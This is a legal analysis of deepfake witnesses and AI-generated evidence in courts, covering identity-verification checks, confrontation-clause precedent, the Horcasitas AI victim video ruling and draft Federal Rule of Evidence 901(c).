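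Witnesses may be unusually easy to clone. Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies* (2026), by two lawyers at the firm Goodwin, notes that a recorded deposition supplies long stretches of clear speech and a well-lit face. It recommends that protective orders, which limit what parties may do with evidence, forbid using AI to manipulate these recordings.

Software can test a voice in three main ways. It can compare the voice with an earlier sample, but voice clones are designed to pass that comparison, and according to the Bloomberg Law article, major banks have reportedly become cautious about identifying customers by voice. It can ask for a random phrase and check that the lips match the sound. This defeats a prepared recording, but someone using live voice-conversion software can say any phrase. It can also search the sound for traces of synthesis,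 but as with video, it has difficulty with unfamiliar generators. Telephone lines make that search harder because they remove part of the sound.

The Homeland Security trials tested faces, so their error rates can't be applied to voices. Without a validated rate for the software, language and type of call involved, a voice score should only prompt other checks. If a witness testifies by telephone, the court should call back on a number found independently.

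### An allegation in Miami-Dade

In 2023 Roy Miller was suing several people in Miami-Dade County, Florida, over statements about him online. A man who said he was a cyber specialist joined a Zoom hearing to object to a subpoena. He looked like the actor Nicolas Cage, and his mouth did not match his words. Miller interrupted to tell the judge that it sounded like a deepfake. After the man was "unable to produce any identification", the judge ended the hearing and wrote "AI?" in the court papers, according to Allen's *AI in the courtroom*, a report for the television station WSVN.

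Miller asked the court to sanction the lawyer he believed was responsible. The judge had not ruled when Allen reported the case, and Hoodline's *Miami Zoom Circus as 'Deepfake' Witness Halts Court Cold* (2026) repeated in February that there was no ruling. No ruling appears to have been published since.

The allegation remains unproved against both the man and the lawyer. A bad connection can put a speaker's lips out of sync with the sound, some people look like film stars, and a real person may not have an identity document with them. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, called the video "clearly fake" after WSVN showed it to her. But the footage was Miller's phone recording of his computer screen, which is much weaker evidence than the original signal.

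Ending the hearing stopped the man from influencing the case, but it also ended the chance to question him. Before disconnecting someone in this position, a judge should take these steps:

- Describe the problem for the record in plain terms, such as "the lips are about a second behind the words", and note whether other people on the call have the same delay.
- Ask the person's name, location and employer, who asked them to appear, and who sent them the link. Put the same questions to the lawyer who called them, and ask how the lawyer checked.
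- Ask for an identity document, and telephone the person through an independently found number while they are still on screen.
- Have the clerk save the court's recording, if there is one, and the video service's log of the account, internet address and joining time. Order the parties to keep their invitations, messages and recordings.
- Set a date for the person to appear in the courtroom or at a supervised location.

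Getting the logs is urgent because video services may delete them. The logs could show whether the man joined from a computer belonging to someone else in the case. Studying a phone recording later could not establish that, though the logs would not prove that a face was fake.

### Genuine witnesses who fail

Temoshok and colleagues tell staff to look for delay, poor synchronisation, and uneven skin tone or resolution as signs of manipulated video. A slow connection or a cheap camera can also cause all of these, so the judge should first ask the witness to reconnect or move to a better signal, and see whether the fault goes away.

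Low light can make passive checks reject genuine people much more often. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive checks on 634 volunteers with three models of phone. They measured only how often the checks rejected genuine people. In office lighting, seven of the nine kept rejections below 3 per cent on every phone, but in low light only one did. Low light raised the odds of a wrongful rejection about fourfold, by the researchers' estimate.

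The phone mattered almost as much as the choice of product. One product rejected nobody in office lighting, but in low light it rejected 66 per cent of people using an iPhone 14 and 4 per cent of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. All three phones tested were fairly recent, so the study does not show how people with much older phones would fare.

The evidence on skin colour is mixed. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested five services on 3,991 people, and one wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. In the first Homeland Security round, differences by race and skin tone were not consistent across the active products, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Howard and colleagues recorded skin tone but reported their low-light results only for the whole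 group, so a court should ask the supplier how much worse its product performs in low light for people with darker skin.

Age made a clearer difference. In the same round of government tests, active checks made errors with 9 per cent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over, a group that includes many witnesses.

A test may require movements that some witnesses can't make, such as turning the head with a neck injury or smiling with facial paralysis. A gaze test like the one Kohler and colleagues propose might wrongly flag someone with strabismus, a misalignment of the eyes, because it estimates where the eyes are pointing. An interpreter delays every response, often by more than the one-second difference between attacks and genuine sessions in Brno, so response times are useless unless the tester allows for the delay.

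Whoever runs the check should ask beforehand whether the witness has a disability or needs an interpreter, and choose requests the witness can follow. A witness who fails should get a second attempt, facing a lamp or using another device. If that fails too, the court should use a check that does not depend on the witness's camera, such as having a clerk or other neutral person meet the witness in person.

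## What the right of confrontation requires in criminal cases

In an American criminal trial, the accused can usually insist that a doubtful witness appear in the courtroom, whereas in a civil case the judge can choose whether to require it. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives every accused person the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him", and since 1965 this *right of confrontation* has bound state courts as well as federal ones. The accused can waive the right. It covers only the prosecution's witnesses, so an alibi witness for the defence can testify by video without raising a confrontation problem, though the court's ordinary rules may still require the witness to attend in person.

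The right of confrontation works as an identity check, although nobody designed it as one. It puts a living witness in the same room as the defendant, who has a strong reason to expose an impostor.

### A name and an address

In *Smith v. Illinois* (1968), the main prosecution witness in a drug case was an informer who called himself James Jordan. He admitted under cross-examination that this was not his real name, but the trial judge would not let the defence ask what it was or where he lived. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that any test of a witness's credibility has to start with their name and address, which help the defence question them in court and investigate them outside it. Two justices added that a judge could excuse a witness from answering for reasons such as personal safety, but only after someone had shown why.

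Outside capital cases, no general rule requires federal prosecutors to name their witnesses before trial, so the defence may first hear a name when the witness takes the stand and have little time to check it. Many states and individual judges require earlier disclosure. Where they don't, a defence lawyer who doubts that a witness is real should ask for the name in advance, or for a pause in the trial to check it.

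### Face to face

In *Coy v. Iowa* (1988), two 13-year-old girls testified from behind a screen that hid the accused from them. The Supreme Court held that this violated his right to meet them face to face, reasoning that it is harder to lie about people in their presence, and harder to do it convincingly. Iowa had relied on a law that presumed such witnesses would suffer trauma, but the Court wanted findings about these two girls.

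Two years later, in *Maryland v. Craig*, the Court allowed an exception by five votes to four. A six-year-old had testified from another room over one-way closed-circuit television. The judge, the jury and the accused could see her, but she could not see the accused. The Court held that a witness may testify out of the accused's presence only if

- this is necessary to further an important public policy; and
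- something else assures the reliability of the testimony.

Protecting a child from trauma can meet the necessity requirement, but the judge must find that the particular child needs the protection, that the accused's presence itself would cause the trauma, and that the distress would be more than slight. The Court based reliability on the oath, full cross-examination, and the jury's ability to watch the witness testify.

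In *Pitts v. Mississippi* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court strictly enforced the necessity requirement. Jeffrey Pitts's four-year-old daughter testified against him from behind a screen, under a state law that gave every child witness a right to one. The prosecution declined to "put on any proof" that she needed it, and the trial judge thought the law left him no choice. The Supreme Court reversed the state court's decision without a full hearing. It held that a judge must "hear evidence" and make a finding about the particular child, even when everyone stays in the same room. The Court did not order a new trial because the state could still try to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error had not contributed to the verdict.

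### Statements from people who stay away

The defence can still question a witness who testifies from behind a screen or by video link, but in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) the witness never appeared. Prosecutors played the jury a recorded police interview with Michael Crawford's wife, who did not testify because state law let him keep her off the stand. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use a *testimonial* statement unless the person who made it testifies, or is unavailable and the accused had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. A statement is testimonial, roughly, if its main purpose was to establish facts for a prosecution. Courts had previously admitted such statements if a judge found them reliable. The Court rejected that approach because the Constitution requires reliability to be tested by cross-examination rather than by a judge's own opinion.

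The right has a few historical exceptions, which must date from the founding of the United States, according to Criminal Legal News. One applies when the accused kept the witness away by wrongdoing, although in *Giles v. California* (2008) the Court limited it to people who acted to prevent the testimony.

Three later decisions applied *Crawford* to forensic analysts, who are probably the easiest prosecution witnesses to replace with a piece of paper.

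| Decision | What prosecutors offered | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) | Sworn certificates that a substance was cocaine | An analyst can be careless or dishonest, and cross-examination can expose this |
| *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) | A blood-alcohol report, presented by a colleague who had not done or watched the test | The colleague could not say what the analyst had done, or why the analyst was on unpaid leave |
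| *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) | An expert's own opinion, based on an absent analyst's notes | The notes supported the opinion only if they were true, so the jury was in effect hearing the analyst's statements |

In *Smith*, the Court sent the case back for the state courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial. If they were not, the accused had no right to confront the person who wrote them.

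These decisions make it hard to convict anyone on a laboratory report from an analyst who does not exist, provided the defence objects. Many states require the accused to demand the analyst's attendance within a set time after receiving the report. An accused who misses the deadline loses the right to confront the analyst, and the report goes to the jury without the analyst's testimony.

The rule may not last in its present form. In March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Franklin v. New York*, Justice Samuel Alito questioned *Crawford*'s reading of the word "witnesses". In a statement reprinted in Hall Approved's *Franklin v. New York*, he argued that elsewhere the Constitution uses the word for people who testify in court. If the Court adopted that view, someone who only wrote a statement might not count as a witness, and only the hearsay rules would protect the accused from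 a statement attributed to an invented person.

*Crawford* already leaves several ways for false evidence to reach a jury. Emergency calls are usually not testimonial if the caller is seeking help, so a jury could hear a cloned voice on such a call without seeing the caller. Remarks to friends are also usually not testimonial, and neither are most business records. Federal appeals courts have generally held that data produced by a machine alone is not a witness's statement, so the rules on reliability and authentication, rather than the right of confrontation, govern the face-recognition match discussed earlier.

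The right also applies mainly at trial. A grand jury, the panel that decides whether to charge someone with a serious federal crime, can rely on hearsay. Confrontation therefore could not have prevented the indictment in *Hernandez*, where an informant's false recording led to charges against an innocent person. Most American convictions follow guilty pleas, in which the accused gives up the right to question witnesses.

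### Gigante, Yates and the two-way link

*Craig* involved a one-way link, but on a modern video call the witness and the accused can see each other. Whether that counts as confrontation is still disputed. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to send Congress a proposed rule that would have allowed two-way video in federal criminal trials. Justice Antonin Scalia, the author of *Coy* and a dissenter in *Craig*, wrote that virtual confrontation might protect "virtual constitutional rights" but doubted that it could protect real ones.

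The most permissive of the leading decisions is *United States v. Gigante* (1999), from the federal appeals court in New York. Peter Savino, a former associate of the Mafia boss Vincent Gigante, was dying of cancer in the witness protection programme and testified by two-way video from a secret location. The court upheld this without applying *Craig*'s test, because Savino had to testify with Gigante in view. Instead it borrowed the standard for criminal depositions, which allows remote evidence when exceptional circumstances make it fair.

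The federal appeals court in Atlanta disagreed in *United States v. Yates* (2006). Two witnesses in Australia had refused to travel to Alabama, and the trial judge let them testify by two-way video because their evidence was crucial. The appeals court applied *Craig* and found that video was not necessary. Prosecutors always want crucial evidence, so accepting the judge's reason would have allowed video whenever a witness preferred not to travel. The prosecution could also have taken depositions in Australia with the defendants present.

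In *United States v. Carter* (2018), the federal appeals court for the western states followed *Yates*. The witness, an alleged victim of sex trafficking, could not travel because she was seven months pregnant. The court held that video testimony was not necessary because the judge could have postponed the part of the trial that concerned her or ordered a deposition. The Michigan Supreme Court was stricter in *People v. Jemison* (2020), where a laboratory analyst had testified by video from another state. The court limited *Craig* to child victims and applied *Crawford* to everyone else.

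*Yates* has the better argument. Criminal depositions are acceptable because the accused is normally in the room with the witness. The *Gigante* court oddly applied the test for depositions to a video link, which lacks that feature. In *United States v. Patterson*, Bays (2024) wrote that video testimony from prosecution witnesses is ordinarily "a nonstarter" in American courts, and asked what the New York court should do now.

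*Pitts* does not settle the question, because it concerned a child who testified behind a screen and nobody asked the Court to reconsider *Craig*. In a Confrontation Blog post titled *Pitts v. Mississippi* (2025), law professor Richard Friedman saw a hint in the opinion that *Craig* will survive. He also took the opinion's opening paragraph, which describes the exception only in terms of child abuse, as a sign that the Court would not extend it to adults. One paragraph is weak evidence for that, especially in a case with no adult witness.

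Some courts still allow adult witnesses to testify by video. In 2025 the Supreme Court of Guam let a former medical examiner testify by two-way video in a murder case. The doctor had performed the autopsy before moving to Ohio, and prosecutors argued that nobody else could give the same evidence about the cause of death. The court applied *Craig*'s test and limited its ruling to what it called the unique facts. Decisions such as *Bullcoming* increase the pressure for such exceptions because they stop prosecutors from having a colleague who works nearby testify in the expert's place.

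Marsh (2026), in *Much Ado About Virtually Nothing*, argues that history and tradition provide no guidance on two-way video. If so, courts have to work out what purpose face-to-face meetings serve. One possible purpose is protection against impostors.

### Does easy impersonation strengthen the case for presence?

The right of confrontation requires, to some extent, that courts verify who is testifying by video. The reliability requirement in *Maryland v. Craig* depends on the person on the screen being the witness. An oath does not deter someone prosecutors cannot identify, and watching a face for signs of lying is pointless if software generated the face. Testifying in the courtroom rules out a face swap and lets the accused, who may know the real witness, see the whole person and tell the defence lawyer at once if something is wrong.

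Supervised video can secure identity almost as well as testimony in person. If the medical examiner had testified from a courthouse in Ohio under a clerk's supervision, a face swap would have been no easier than in the courtroom on Guam, and a human impostor with convincing identity papers could have fooled either court. When the witness is a public official with many former colleagues, calling one of them would probably do more to confirm the witness's identity than flying the witness to Guam.

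There is also little evidence that impostors are getting into criminal trials this way. No published American ruling appears to have found that a prosecution witness on a live video link was AI-generated. The false witness in *Mendones*, the California civil case, appeared in recordings. *Crawford* would keep such recordings out of a criminal trial if prosecutors offered them without calling the woman to testify.

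However, supervision only addresses doubts about identity. A prosecutor who proves beyond doubt that the right person is on the screen must still show why that person cannot come to court. The accused is entitled to a face-to-face meeting, which tests a truthful witness's memory and makes it harder for a dishonest witness to lie. An identity check does neither. *Pitts* supports this view. The Mississippi Supreme Court had relied partly on the fact that nobody disputed who the alleged abuser was, and the US Supreme Court replied that the right does not depend on such a dispute.

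The risk of impersonation is therefore a better reason to regulate video testimony than to ban it. If a court finds remote testimony necessary, it should insist on a supervised location as part of *Craig*'s reliability requirement. Unsupervised testimony from home gives the accused much less protection, even if the picture is just as clear.

### Witnesses whose names are withheld

Some witnesses, such as a neighbour who saw a gang killing, have good reason to hide who they are. Withholding their names protects them, but it also removes the defence's main way to check that they are real.

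American courts usually prefer partial measures to permanent anonymity. A judge may delay disclosure of a witness's name until shortly before trial, or give the name to the defence lawyer on condition that the client does not learn it. In *Alvarado v. Superior Court* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that the prosecution could not permanently hide the identities of crucial witnesses to a jail killing from the defence, even though those witnesses faced serious danger.

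The federal appeals court in New Orleans allowed more in *United States v. El-Mezain* (2011), a case about funding for Hamas. Two Israeli officials testified under false names, and the defence never learned their real ones. The court accepted that disclosure would endanger them and found that the defence had plenty of other material for cross-examination. The defence could challenge what the witnesses said, but it had to rely on two governments to confirm who they were.

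In the English case *R v Davis* (2008), the House of Lords held that a murder trial had been unfair because the decisive witnesses were anonymous. Parliament quickly passed a law to allow anonymous evidence, and the current version is in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. A judge must find that anonymity is necessary, for example for someone's safety, that the trial will still be fair, and that the evidence is important enough to justify it.

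Two of the Act's rules matter for detecting a synthetic persona. Prosecutors who apply for an order must normally tell the judge who the witness is, though they need not tell the defence. The court also may not screen the witness from the judge and jury, or alter the voice so much that they cannot hear the witness's natural voice. Documentary makers have used AI to give people at risk a different face that keeps their expressions. The Act would probably prevent an English court from showing jurors such a face, even though it would reveal more of the witness's manner than a blurred one.

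The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 states and applies Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives defendants the right to question prosecution witnesses or have someone else question them. In *Kostovski v. the Netherlands* (1989), the court found a violation after a conviction that rested largely on anonymous statements. A magistrate had interviewed one of the witnesses without knowing who the person was, and the court said this affected how well the person's reliability could be tested. In *Doorson v. the Netherlands* (1996), the court found no violation. The judge who interviewed the anonymous witnesses knew their identities, and the defence lawyer was present and could ask questions.

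The European Court of Human Rights asks whether there was a good reason for anonymity, whether the conviction rested solely or decisively on the anonymous witness's evidence, and whether other safeguards made up for the handicap to the defence. Since *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. the United Kingdom* (2011), decisive evidence from a witness the defence could not properly examine has not automatically made a trial unfair, but the court requires stronger safeguards.

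| Who knows the name | Who can check that the witness is real |
|---|---|
| Everyone in court | The accused, both sides' lawyers, and any member of the public who knows the witness |
| The prosecution, the judge and the defence lawyer | The lawyer can investigate, but cannot ask the client about the name |
| The prosecution and the judge | The judge, mostly from material that the prosecution supplies |
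| The police or prosecution alone | Nobody independent of the case against the accused |

Giving the judge the witness's name is a useful safeguard only if the judge checks that it belongs to the person in the next room, which a name in a sealed file cannot prove. The judge should see an original identity document, confirm it with the issuer, and learn how the police first found the witness. A lawyer with no connection to either side could do this, and could also look for links between the witness and the accused that the police had missed.

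### State v. Horcasitas

An AI likeness can mislead a court about whose words it is hearing, even when everyone knows the likeness is artificial and the witness's existence is not in question. An Arizona court had to deal with this problem after an AI likeness of a man who had been killed spoke at his killer's sentencing.

Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, 37, during a road-rage confrontation in 2021. A jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury rejected his claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, after relatives and friends had spoken, Pelkey's sister Stacey Wales played a video in which an AI copy of her brother addressed the court. She had written his lines. Her husband made the video, according to KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals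 orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026). WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* reported that her lawyer had learned of it only the night before and was hesitant at first.

Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026) quotes the appeal judges' opinion. The figure in the video introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice. It called the video "a true representation" of who he was, unlike how he had been portrayed in the courtroom, and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." Real footage of Pelkey appeared in between.

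Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI." He said that it felt genuine, that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" fitted the character others had described, and that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. The standard term under Arizona law is 10.5 years, and it was the most he could impose because the state had not alleged aggravating factors. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* adds that a sentence of more than two years for endangerment would run concurrently. Prosecutors had wanted consecutive terms, so the total was shorter than they had requested.

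Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike copy gave imagined statements undeserved authority. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family replied that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencing. The state also called it reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and his lines in the video matched something he had written, which another relative had read to the court. The family had its own lawyer and filed a separate brief, according to the docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026).

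On 30 September 2026 the three appeal judges unanimously affirmed the conviction, cancelled the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. They compared the AI video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which the Arizona Supreme Court had narrowly accepted in 2013. The photographs showed something that had happened, whereas the video, they wrote, showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". They said it removed the "interpretive distance" between what a family believes a dead man would have said and what he did say. The video was labelled at the start, but the judges wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error." They did not object to the real footage.

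Their reasoning about the source of the words is convincing. If Wales had said, "I think Chris would forgive you", Judge Lang could have asked himself how well she knew her brother's mind. The video presented the same guess in Pelkey's face and voice. Lang knew the video was artificial, but his remarks suggest that he still took the forgiveness as Pelkey's.

The judges' finding that the video harmed Horcasitas is easier to question. Its message was forgiveness, which would normally help a defendant, and the judges admitted that the record did not show exactly how it affected the sentence, though they were satisfied that it had played some part. It may have made the victim more vivid and his death seem worse. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes Wales as saying that she meant to sway the sentencing judge. Wales also says that he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned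 the video once, although the excerpt of his remarks in the opinion refers to it several times. He had plenty of other material, including nearly 50 letters from family and friends, according to CBS News.

Others would allow such videos. A May 2025 legal commentary, reposted as Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing*, called them a useful innovation that courts should generally accept within reasonable limits. Wales argues that a family has only one hearing to convey a whole life to a stranger. But the ruling still lets families use genuine recordings, photographs and their own words, so they mainly lose the ability to attribute words to a dead person who never said them.

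### What the ruling leaves open

The court decided the case under the right to due process, which forbids a sentencing hearing so unfair that it prejudices the defendant, not under the right of confrontation. Since *Williams v. New York* (1949), sentencing judges have been able to consider reports and statements from people who never testify, and most courts hold that the right of confrontation does not apply at ordinary sentencing hearings. The information must still be reliable enough to use, and the video was not.

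Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the court reviewed the video only for *fundamental error* because Horcasitas had not objected when Wales played it. That standard is harder for a defendant to meet than the usual one, but Horcasitas still succeeded. A defendant who objects at once should have a stronger case.

The opinion is published, so it binds Arizona's trial courts unless a higher court disagrees, but courts elsewhere need not follow it. It does not cover a living witness who approves every word an avatar speaks. The judges also did not have to consider an AI copy of a victim shown at trial. At trial, the video would face more basic objections, because Pelkey never made the statements and his sister has no personal knowledge of what he would have thought after his death.

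It is also unclear whether Wales may read the same script aloud. She told Gault that she was prepared to, and that she expected the same judge to preside. The reasoning allows her to say what she believes her brother felt. If she reads the lines in the first person, as though he were speaking, the defence could object that they still present her guess as his statement, but a judge looking at her would find it much easier to remember that the words are hers. As of early October, the court had not set a date. No report of a petition to the Arizona Supreme Court appears to have been published since.

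### Avatars that argue, and voices for people who cannot speak

Jerome Dewald, whose avatar surprised the New York appeal judges in March 2025, used it to present his argument. He was representing himself in *Dewald v. MassMutual*, an employment dispute, and the court had agreed to let him play a video. According to Fortune, when the presiding judge, Sallie Manzanet-Daniels, asked whether the man on screen was his lawyer, he answered at once, "I generated that. That's not a real person." She objected that he had not told the court this when he asked to play the video.

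Disclosure would have solved most of the problem in *Dewald*, because a legal argument's merit doesn't depend on who delivers it, and Dewald was there to answer for his. It was not enough for the video in *Horcasitas*, since the value of a victim's forgiveness depends entirely on whether the victim gave it. The Arizona Supreme Court itself uses AI presenters, called Daniel and Victoria, to explain its decisions on YouTube, but nobody could mistake their words for a real person's memories. According to Voice Media Group, the justices approve the scripts, some of which ChatGPT helps to draft.

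A witness who cannot speak, perhaps because of motor neurone disease, may type answers for a computer to read aloud, and AI can now use old recordings to make the computer's voice resemble the witness's own. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress with a degenerative brain disease, gave a speech in the House of Representatives this way in 2024. No published ruling appears to decide whether a witness may testify in a cloned voice. There should be no general objection, because the witness is present, takes the oath, chooses the words and can answer further questions. American courts must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people.

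The danger is that the software may supply words as well as the voice. Many speech devices predict the next word, and newer ones can suggest whole sentences from a few letters. Courts have faced a similar problem with facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand at a keyboard. Controlled tests found that the helpers were producing the words, usually without realising it.

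In those tests, the tester showed the disabled person something that the helper had not seen, then asked what it was. A judge can test a device the same way before testimony starts, by asking the witness to describe an object that the software has no information about. The witness should testify with sentence suggestions switched off, if they can manage without them, and with the screen visible to both sides' lawyers. If they need the suggestions, the device should record what it offered and what the witness chose, so that the cross-examiner can ask about the difference. If the software adds emotion on its own, a plain synthetic voice is safer than a cloned one, since jurors might otherwise hear grief or anger that the witness did not express.

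## Deciding a dispute over whether a recording is genuine

A recording cannot answer questions as a witness with a speech device can, so when one party offers it as genuine and the other says AI made it, the court needs other evidence. The judge first decides whether the jury may see or hear the recording, and the jury then decides whether to believe it. Lawyers and rule-makers disagree mostly about how sure the judge should be that the recording is genuine before letting the jury see or hear it.

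### How a recording gets before a jury

Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine. Rule 104(b) sets the same low standard whenever evidence is relevant only if some other fact is true. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that a judge applying this standard does not weigh the witnesses' credibility or decide whether the fact is true. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most other preliminary questions.

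Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of sufficient proof. These matter most for recordings:

- A witness with knowledge, such as the person who filmed the video, says that it is what the party claims.
- An expert or the jury compares it with a sample already shown to be genuine.
- Its contents and circumstances point to its source. A voicemail might use a family nickname and answer a question from an earlier message.
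- Somebody who knows the speaker identifies the voice.
- Somebody describes the system that made the recording and shows that it works, which helps with a security camera that nobody was watching.

A fake recording can pass several of these tests even when the witness vouching for it is honest. A cloned voice may convince the speaker's sister, and a forger can find a nickname in old messages and use it in the recording.

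Under Rule 902, some items need no supporting witness to show they are genuine. Newspapers qualify automatically. Since 2017, the rule has also covered the output of an electronic system and data copied from a device, if a qualified person certifies them in writing and the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect them. For copied data, the certificate usually relies on a *hash*, a number calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but both could be copies of a deepfake. The opponent may still dispute the item in front of the jury.

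In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended amendments to Rule 104 for public comment. The amendments would not raise the standard for recordings, because the new sentence requiring a preponderance of the evidence begins "Unless otherwise provided in these rules", and Rule 901(a) sets a different standard.

### When a party simply says "deepfake"

Judges have disagreed about what to do when a party claims that a recording is fake but offers little support. The leading example is *Matter of M.S.*, which New York's highest court decided in February 2026. The evidence in family court included videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The high court held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. A memorandum by Daniel Capra, in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, quotes the opinions at length.

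The videos showed furniture and other details that were in the room. The majority thought this proved little, because most fakes start from real pictures and change only the part that matters. The majority also noted that one party who had held the files was technically skilled. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that any litigant who alleged a deepfake could now force the other side to hire a video authentication expert. Judge Troutman, also dissenting, asked how a party could disprove an unfounded accusation if circumstantial evidence no longer counted.

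The majority was right that the matching sofa cannot help show whether the video is genuine if the forger had pictures of the room, because the sofa would match either way. But the dissenters had the better view of who should have to produce evidence first. Many people have some technical skill, so if that is enough to cast doubt on a video, almost any video from a family dispute could be challenged.

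Federal trial judges have mostly accepted recordings on much less evidence. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in Virginia about a settlement agreement, the defendant said that a recorded telephone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. The ruling was correct under Rule 901, but a good voice clone would pass the same test.

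Even a weak claim can take a lot of work to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing over a fight with casino security alleged that someone had altered the surveillance footage to include speech he never uttered, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in it. The police department's systems administrator and a forensic analyst for the casino's owner both gave evidence that the files were original, and the judge watched the footage privately before rejecting the claim. The plaintiff offered only his own belief in rebuttal. Because he sought a penalty for evidence tampering, he had to prove the tampering by a preponderance of the evidence. If he had just objected to the footage, the casino would have needed to meet only the low standard of Rule 901.

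### What draft Rule 901(c) would require

Draft Rule 901(c) would settle which side must present evidence first, and would raise the standard of proof once there is real reason to doubt the recording. The version in the May 2026 report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules works as follows.

1. The opponent must give reasonable notice before trial of any plan to present evidence of fabrication, unless the court orders otherwise.
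2. The opponent must then produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Without it, the judge makes no inquiry.
3. If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

The committee's report at one point puts the last burden on the opponent, but the text of the rule puts it on the proponent.

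Both sides of the dispute now face the same standard, evidence "sufficient to support a finding". The opponent only has to convince the judge that a reasonable jury could find the recording fake. A reasonable jury could often reach either conclusion on the same evidence, which is why the judge then has to decide.

The draft note adds that meeting one of the examples in Rule 901(b) would no longer be enough at the last step. Testimony from a witness who recognises the speaker would ordinarily not meet the burden, because the witness may honestly believe that a deepfake is real.

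The rule would also cover items offered under Rule 902, so a party could not avoid the inquiry by attaching a certificate. The note gives newspapers and other publications as the most obvious examples. It is less clear how the rule would apply to the forged vehicle title that Judge Yew described, once a clerk has recorded it and issued a certified copy. The proponent could argue that the copy is authentic because it is a true copy of the public record. A sensible court would examine the document originally filed, but the draft does not require this.

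### The same video under both rules

Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a collapsed wall. She offers a 40-second video in which the builder appears to admit that he left out the steel. She says she received it from an unknown number. The hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when the other side offers them, so it does not bar the video. A former employee says the face and voice are the builder's, but the builder says AI made the video.

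Under today's rule, the jury sees the video because a reasonable jury could believe the employee. The builder might then prove that he was on a flight when the file was supposedly recorded, and that his clothes and background match an interview on his company's website. Even if the judge then puts the chance that the video is genuine at 40 per cent, the jury will probably still see it, because reasonable jurors might disagree. The builder's remaining option is Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

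Under the draft, the builder would have to give notice before trial. The flight records and the interview would probably be enough to start an inquiry, and the homeowner would then have to persuade the judge that the video is genuine. The employee's word would ordinarily not be enough, so the homeowner would need more direct evidence, such as the phone that recorded the video or testimony from the person who held it. If the judge found only a 40 per cent chance that the video was genuine, the judge would exclude it.

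| What the builder offers | What the homeowner offers | Today | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remark that deepfakes are easy to make | The employee | Jury sees it | Jury sees it |
| His oath that he never said it | The employee | Jury sees it | Depends on whether the oath is enough to start an inquiry |
| Flight records and the matching interview | The employee | Jury probably sees it | Judge would ordinarily exclude it |
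| Flight records and the matching interview | The phone and the person who filmed him | Jury sees it | Jury sees it if the judge finds it more likely than not genuine |

Even if the judge admits the video, the builder can tell the jury that it is fake and present his evidence again. At the May meeting, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, compared this to a disputed confession. The trial judge decides whether the police coerced the confession, and if the judge admits it, the accused can still argue coercion to the jury.

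The difference between the rules matters less in a trial without a jury. The same judge decides whether to admit the video and how much weight to give it, and a judge who thinks it is probably fake is unlikely to rely on it under either rule.

### Gaps in the draft

Committee members disagreed about the point in the second row of the table. Furman suggested that an accused person could start an inquiry quite easily, for instance by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the oath sufficient, and that a simple claim would not be enough. Furman seems to be right about the effect of the wording. If one witness's testimony can support a finding that a recording is genuine, it is hard to see why one witness's sworn denial could not support a finding that it is fake. The threshold would then stop lawyers from making idle suggestions,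 but a party willing to lie under oath could still meet it.

Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, raised the opposite difficulty, asking how an honest opponent could make the initial showing if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra admitted the problem but thought other signs might be enough, such as the device a file came from or the files stored around it. That works when the opponent can inspect the device, but a defendant who receives a clip from a stranger's closed account may have nothing to inspect. The draft would therefore probably help least against the most careful forgers.

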